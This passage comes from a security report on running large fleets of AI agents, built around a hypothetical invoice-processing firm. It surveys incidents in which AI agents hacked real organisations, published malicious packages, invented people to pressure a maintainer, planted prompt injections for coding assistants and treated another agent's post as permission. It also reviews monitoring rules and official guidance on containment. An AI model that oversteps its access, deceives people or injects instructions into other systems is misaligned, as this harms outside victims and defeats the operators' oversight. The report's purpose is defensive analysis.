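or one in 8,000. If all three depend on the same package server, and the attacker has a 5% chance of taking over that server, the chance is one in 20. The firm would have this problem if its payment rules, its logs and its off switch all ran on the server that runs the agents.

Cleanup was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package server's storage. They used it to regain administrator access and then read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. After a hijacking, an operator therefore has to replace every credential the attacker could have seen, even if the attacker has gone.

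### Which fixes are in place

| Organisation | Reported as done | Unfinished at the time of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Closed the route the attackers used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials | A wider replacement of credentials as a precaution |
| JFrog, by 28 July | Released an update to Artifactory | None reported |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, required stronger sandboxes there and shut down the internal model | Automatic shutdown of dangerous tests, continuous attack testing by its own models, and training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions |

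Willison reports that JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Outsiders can verify that update more easily than the other fixes, but it protects only organisations that install it. Evidence for the other fixes comes mainly from the companies themselves, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

In August, OpenAI also introduced a rule that models' written reasoning must be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In October, it said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Astra is newer than Sol, so this confirms only part of what the rule requires.

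OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would do against something new, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments.

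In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

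Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that an error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta did not identify the company, and it is unclear how much damage the changes did.

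In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta contains its models and who approves tests with reduced safeguards. One problem in Irregular's test environments affected both companies' models, which also shows the risk of competing developers sharing a supplier.

AISI's case involved more deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations or otherwise outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

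In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A reader's summary of AISI's technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), adds that some agents ran out of tokens, which limit how much text they can process. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

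### Whether the models captured other AI systems

None of these published accounts describes a frontier model taking control of a deployed narrow AI system. At Hugging Face, the agents took servers and credentials, which is what critics would expect when they ask why an attacker would bother with narrow AI systems. The agents were good at this, so they had little need to go through a narrow system.

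The agents did gain access that an attacker could have used to affect many AI systems. Hugging Face supplies models and data to many organisations. An agent changed one of its private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed without being merged. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted software image on the package server with their own, though OpenAI found no sign that another workload ran it. The agents were trying to pass a test, and tampering with public models wouldn't have helped. An attacker with a different goal might have used the same access to plant backdoors.

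They also copied the code of an internal Hugging Face program called moon-bot and got into a storage area named moon-bot-memory. OpenAI doesn't say whether moon-bot is an AI system, and it reports no changes to the memory. If the bot is an AI system, anyone with write access to that storage could have planted lasting instructions for it.

A narrow AI system helped Hugging Face discover the intrusion. The system uses a language model to sort security records and pick out suspicious activity. The company then tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the material, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. A model that reads an intruder's commands is exposed to prompt injections, and the later GLM-5.3 resisted them poorly in the swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues. A company that follows Hugging Face's example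 should not let such a model change or delete anything.

In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did compromise an automated system through its inputs. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 got the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to reach further systems. Anthropic doesn't describe the scanner as AI, but its job was much like an invoice agent's in that it had to open material from strangers. The company could have applied least privilege by keeping useful credentials where the scanner couldn't access them.

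AISI's case comes closest to the hijacking of deployed AI systems. An agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent aimed one set at coding assistants that might review its malicious code. The agent also sent people messages meant to get them or their coding tools to run such code. Nobody had suggested any of this to the agent, so a frontier model can choose prompt injection on its own as one of several ways to reach a goal. AISI does not report that any coding assistant followed the instructions.

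In the OpenAI incident, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline on a shared board, and the first took this as permission and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. The exchange shows in a real attack the misplaced trust that Wu and colleagues measured in their experiments, though it involved two frontier agents with similar goals rather than a strong system hijacking a weak one.

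### Misalignment or careless testing

Some critics see these cases mainly as careless testing. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions observers who thought AISI should obviously not have allowed open internet access. Others said evaluators should not be surprised when models given a hacking task end up hacking real systems. Anthropic also considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

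OpenAI, by contrast, calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, but admits that its safeguards and its response to warnings were inadequate. Observers told Booth that the incident was the first real case of losing control of an AI system (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). One of the outside investigators calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

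Poor test design gave the models the opportunity, but it does not explain why some continued after recognising that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and never stopped for that reason, although in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 similarly judged that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was probably real, but apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test. Some of AISI's agents also went beyond the challenge even though AISI had given them everything they needed to solve it as intended.

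The spreadsheet agent of 8 May is harder for the critics to explain, because nobody had asked it to hack anything. It was missing some files and tried to break through a server to get them. If the accounting firm used a frontier model for an ordinary task and a file was missing, the same tendency could lead the model to break into another company's systems. One failed attempt during training is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

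The two explanations also overlap, because careless training may have helped create the misalignment that later testing exposed through similar carelessness. OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. METR wants investigators to be able to establish causes by searching training data and retraining models with parts of it removed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

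In tests from November 2026, Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Help Net Security reports. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The weak sandbox can't explain a twelvefold difference between models, so the models' own tendencies must matter a great deal. The set-up matters too, since OpenAI found that its product software and instructions can cut such behaviour more than 100-fold.

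The improvement may be smaller in real use. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and it may behave better when it suspects one. Even 3.1% would be a high rate for a model that runs many times in a weak sandbox. If each run independently had a 3.1% chance of such a breach, the chance of at least one in 100 runs would be about 96%.

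## Official guidance and expert judgement on running many agents

Government agencies and security experts mostly advise organisations to assume that some of their AI agents will misbehave or be hijacked, and to limit in advance the damage those agents could do. They disagree about whether this is enough for work in which one failure could kill people. Most of the advice draws on long experience with ordinary software, and hardly any of it draws on tests of whole fleets of agents.

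### What the agencies recommend

The broadest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with its counterparts in the UK, Canada and New Zealand and two US bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Paying bills is hardly low-risk, so an accounting firm that followed this advice strictly could let its agents fill in payment forms only if something other than the model controlled whether the payment went through.

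One of the five invented scenarios in that guidance resembles the invoice fleet. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's name.

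David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on the rule that while a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is close to Biba's rule from 1977 and has the same drawback for invoice agents. He says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries. In a fleet, this works only if someone sees the failures from all the agents together.

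US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also suit those that deploy them. They include least privilege, machines that are discarded after one use, fast ways to stop agents, and drills.

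NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count a prompt injection as an instruction. If a misaligned frontier model hijacked the invoice agents, the frontier model's operator would therefore have a control incident, while the accounting firm would have an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Each might see only its own part of the attack, as when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in without knowing whose models were responsible. The agencies recommend that operators set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, which could shorten the delay in identifying the source.

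OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, updated its list for language-model applications in August. Prompt injection came first for the third time. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that supply chain risks came fourth and poisoned data or models fifth. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do.

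All these bodies agree on giving agents little access, and none of them relies on the model's judgement alone.

### What the advice rests on

OWASP's ranking comes mainly from a vote by practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP also analysed 7,714 incidents this year, and that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals preferred stolen credentials or if victims didn't recognise injections. Comparing firms with and without strong defences would help settle the question.

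Much of the other advice draws analogies with older security problems. A NIST blog post describes many of the identity problems of agents as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found that respondents to a US government request for comments widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The analogy is strong for credentials, since a stolen key gives the same access whether a person or an agent held it. It is weaker for a model's behaviour. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, without an equivalent fix.

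ASD's ACSC and its partners admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. The table therefore compares their main recommendations with the experiments and cases in earlier sections.

| Recommendation | Kind of support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and fixed rules outside the model | Tests and incidents | Strong for actions that the rules forbid |
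| Separate, short-lived credentials | Incidents and analogy | Strong, since shared credentials helped the attackers at both OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Filters for prompt injection | Tests | Weak against attackers who adapt |
| Human approval of important actions | Analogy and a simulation | Good for a few requests, poor for thousands |
| Staged updates, revocation and ways to stop agents | Analogy and incidents | Plausible, but mostly untested on hijacked agents |
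| Approval by several agents | Analogy | Doubtful if the agents share a model |

The joint guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If two agents each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad requests get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same requests, the second agent adds almost no protection, and about 10% still get through.

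### Measures for the whole fleet

Once one agent has been hijacked, the firm needs to find the others at risk, cut off their access and keep paying urgent bills. Every system that makes this easier also gives whoever controls it power over all 2,000 agents.

An inventory records each agent's owner, model version, tools and credentials. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regularly comparing it with the agents that are running and refusing access to any agent not listed. The firm could look up which agents run the same model as a hijacked one, and an agent left running for a former client would lose its access. But anyone who can edit the inventory can register a hostile agent or delete all the genuine ones. The agents should be unable to change the inventory, and the firm should keep an offline copy.

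Separate identities and short-lived credentials reduce what a thief gains. Suppose the firm uses one master key for the payment system and changes the key once a year. Someone who steals it at a random moment gets access to 2,000 clients for an average of six months. If each agent instead has its own credential that lasts 15 minutes, a thief gets access to one client for an average of seven and a half minutes. Expiry doesn't help against a hijacked agent that keeps working, though, because the agent is genuine and can collect a new credential every 15 minutes.

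The service that issues the credentials then becomes the main target, because an attacker who controls it can create valid ones for every client. If it breaks down for more than 15 minutes, the fleet stops. The identity systems agents depend on are also still maturing, as the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST. In February, NIST was still asking how organisations might identify agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In late October it published basic design advice, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), but its detailed security controls for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals.

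Revocation means cancelling an agent's access before its credential expires. It takes effect quickly only if something checks every request, so the joint guidance recommends a central service that decides on each one. Without such a service, a fully hijacked fleet working at its usual pace of 30 payments per agent per eight-hour day would propose about 1,900 payments in the 15 minutes before the credentials expired. However, an attacker who takes over the central service can approve any request. The firm must also decide in advance what happens if the service fails. Refusing all requests is the safer default for payments but could be dangerous for a system that controls pumps.

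With staged updates, a bad change reaches only a few agents at first. If the firm updates 20 agents and a fault shows up in 5% of updated agents each day, it has a 64% chance of seeing the fault within one day and 95% within three. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably go unnoticed. Meanwhile, the other 1,980 agents keep the old model and whatever weakness the update was meant to fix. The firm can reduce this risk by tightening the payment rules for every agent at once and staging only the model change.

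Whoever controls the update service can change every agent in the fleet, and attackers tried to reach Amazon Q's users this way. Signing updates helps, and so does requiring a second person to approve the last stage. The joint guidance also recommends being able to return to an earlier version. That ability needs similar protection, because an attacker could use it to bring back a version with a known weakness.

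The firm needs a way to stop the agents that doesn't depend on their cooperation. Sending them all a message to stop would be useless against an attacker who controls what they read. The firm should be able to shut down their programs, cancel their credentials and block their payments at the payment system, because shutting down a program leaves any stolen credential valid. It should save the logs before stopping the agents, and practise the shutdown on running agents, since an untested switch may miss some of them. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to verify containment before they restart, a step that OpenAI got wrong in July. The stop switch is a tempting target, because an attacker who only wants to do harm could use it to halt every client's payments.

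A firm can stop its agents more easily if staff can do the urgent work by hand. If a clerk can process 150 payments a day, replacing the whole fleet would take 400 clerks, which the firm doesn't have. But if only 5% of payments are urgent, 20 clerks could handle those while the rest wait. A firm without such a plan will hesitate to stop its agents on uncertain evidence. The clerks are the weak point in this plan, because they will have broad access and too little time. An attacker might provoke a shutdown and then send them false invoices, so the rule on registered accounts should apply to people as well.

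### One model or several

A firm that runs all its agents on one model can test a fix once and install it everywhere, but a single text may hijack them all. Evidence on how attacks transfer between models suggests that adding a second model can help or hurt. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, successful attacks carried over to a different model in only 12% of trials. But in the rerun of attacks from the competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that had beaten the robust Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

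The next table shows what this could mean when an attacker sends one text to all 2,000 agents. The text's assumed chance of working is 1% on the firm's main model, 1% on the equally robust second model and 5% on the weaker one. If it works on the main model, it works on every agent that runs that model. A text that works on the main model also has a 12% chance of working on the equally robust model and a 60% chance of working on the weaker one.

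| Fleet | Chance of losing any agents | Chance of losing all agents | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% | 20 |
| Half on an equally robust model | 1.9% | 0.12% | 20 |
| Half on a weaker model | 5.4% | 0.6% | 60 |

Adding a second, equally robust model makes a total loss about one-eighth as likely, but nearly doubles the chance of losing half the fleet. Adding a weaker model triples the average loss. The choice therefore depends on whether the firm could survive losing every client's data at once. If it couldn't, an equally robust second model is worth the extra testing and slower fixes.

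A second model also gives the firm a fallback when it has to stop the first. The firm could get much of that benefit by keeping a tested alternative ready on a small part of the fleet. Neither arrangement helps if all the agents share a credential service or host that the attacker can take over. The transfer figures come from individual agents in contests, so they are only a rough guide to how a mixed fleet would fare.

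### Whether agents are fit for critical work

Eric Rescorla argues that AI is too useful to abandon and that nobody knows how to make agents completely secure. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), a working draft, he describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The strength of this approach is that it can limit losses even when an attack on the model succeeds. It suits the invoice fleet well because the firm can calculate the most it could lose in stolen payments. A limit of $5,000 a day for each client still allows a loss of $10 million a day across 2,000 clients, so the firm also needs a limit for the whole fleet. If that limit were $200,000 a day, an attacker who hijacked every agent could steal no more than that in a day, as long as the limit itself held. The limit would not reduce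 the damage from leaked mail.

The AI Now Institute thinks limiting damage is not enough for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted software for security problems. Instructions planted in the software made the agents run the attacker's code on the user's computer, despite the agents' existing safeguards. The researchers argue that better training cannot solve the problem, because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. They also expect human oversight to fail when people are busy, tired of approving requests or too trusting of automation.

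Proponents of agents can reply that the demonstration used agents with permission to run programs. Designs such as CaMeL prevent a model from taking forbidden actions even when it is confused. The demonstration also doesn't compare agents with the people and software they would replace, which attackers can fool or break into too.

This reply works for payments but not for every critical task. Suppose an agent at a water plant summarises sensor readings, and planted text makes it report a dangerous pressure as normal. The agent has broken no rule about its tools, but engineers who trust the report may do nothing. AI Now Institute advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and informs safety-critical decisions, and its case is strongest for agents like this one. An alarm connected directly to the sensors would weaken that case, because the engineers would no longer depend on the agent's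 report alone.

Official advice partly overlaps with this position, since the joint guidance also limits agents to low-risk tasks. But the guidance keeps that limit only until security practices mature, while AI Now's researchers attribute the problem to the basic design of the models. AI Now would also rule out using agents in cyber defence, whereas ASD's ACSC (2026) has published advice on doing so with live monitoring, logs and a way to halt the agents.

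*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI systems as insider risks, like employees who could misuse their access. US policy defines insider risk to include harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency can take precautions without first settling whether a model has bad intentions. But most existing rules refer to "a person", even though models now work on classified networks and a US military AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. The memo recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if a model gets past both.

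The memo is mainly about models that pursue their own goals, but treating agents as insiders could also help companies against hijacking. Employees can also fall under someone else's control, and a company that took this approach would make sure that an authorised person could always stop an agent mid-task.

Pistillo and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in laboratory tests doesn't mean that deployed models will act the same way. Hijacking also differs from disloyalty, because a model that passes every test of its own conduct may still obey a planted email. Limits on access carry over well from employees to agents, but some other methods don't. Companies often notice dishonest employees because they behave differently from colleagues, but if one text hijacks 2,000 copies of the same model, they may all change together and none will stand out. The firm would then have to compare their payments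 with last month's instead of with each other's.
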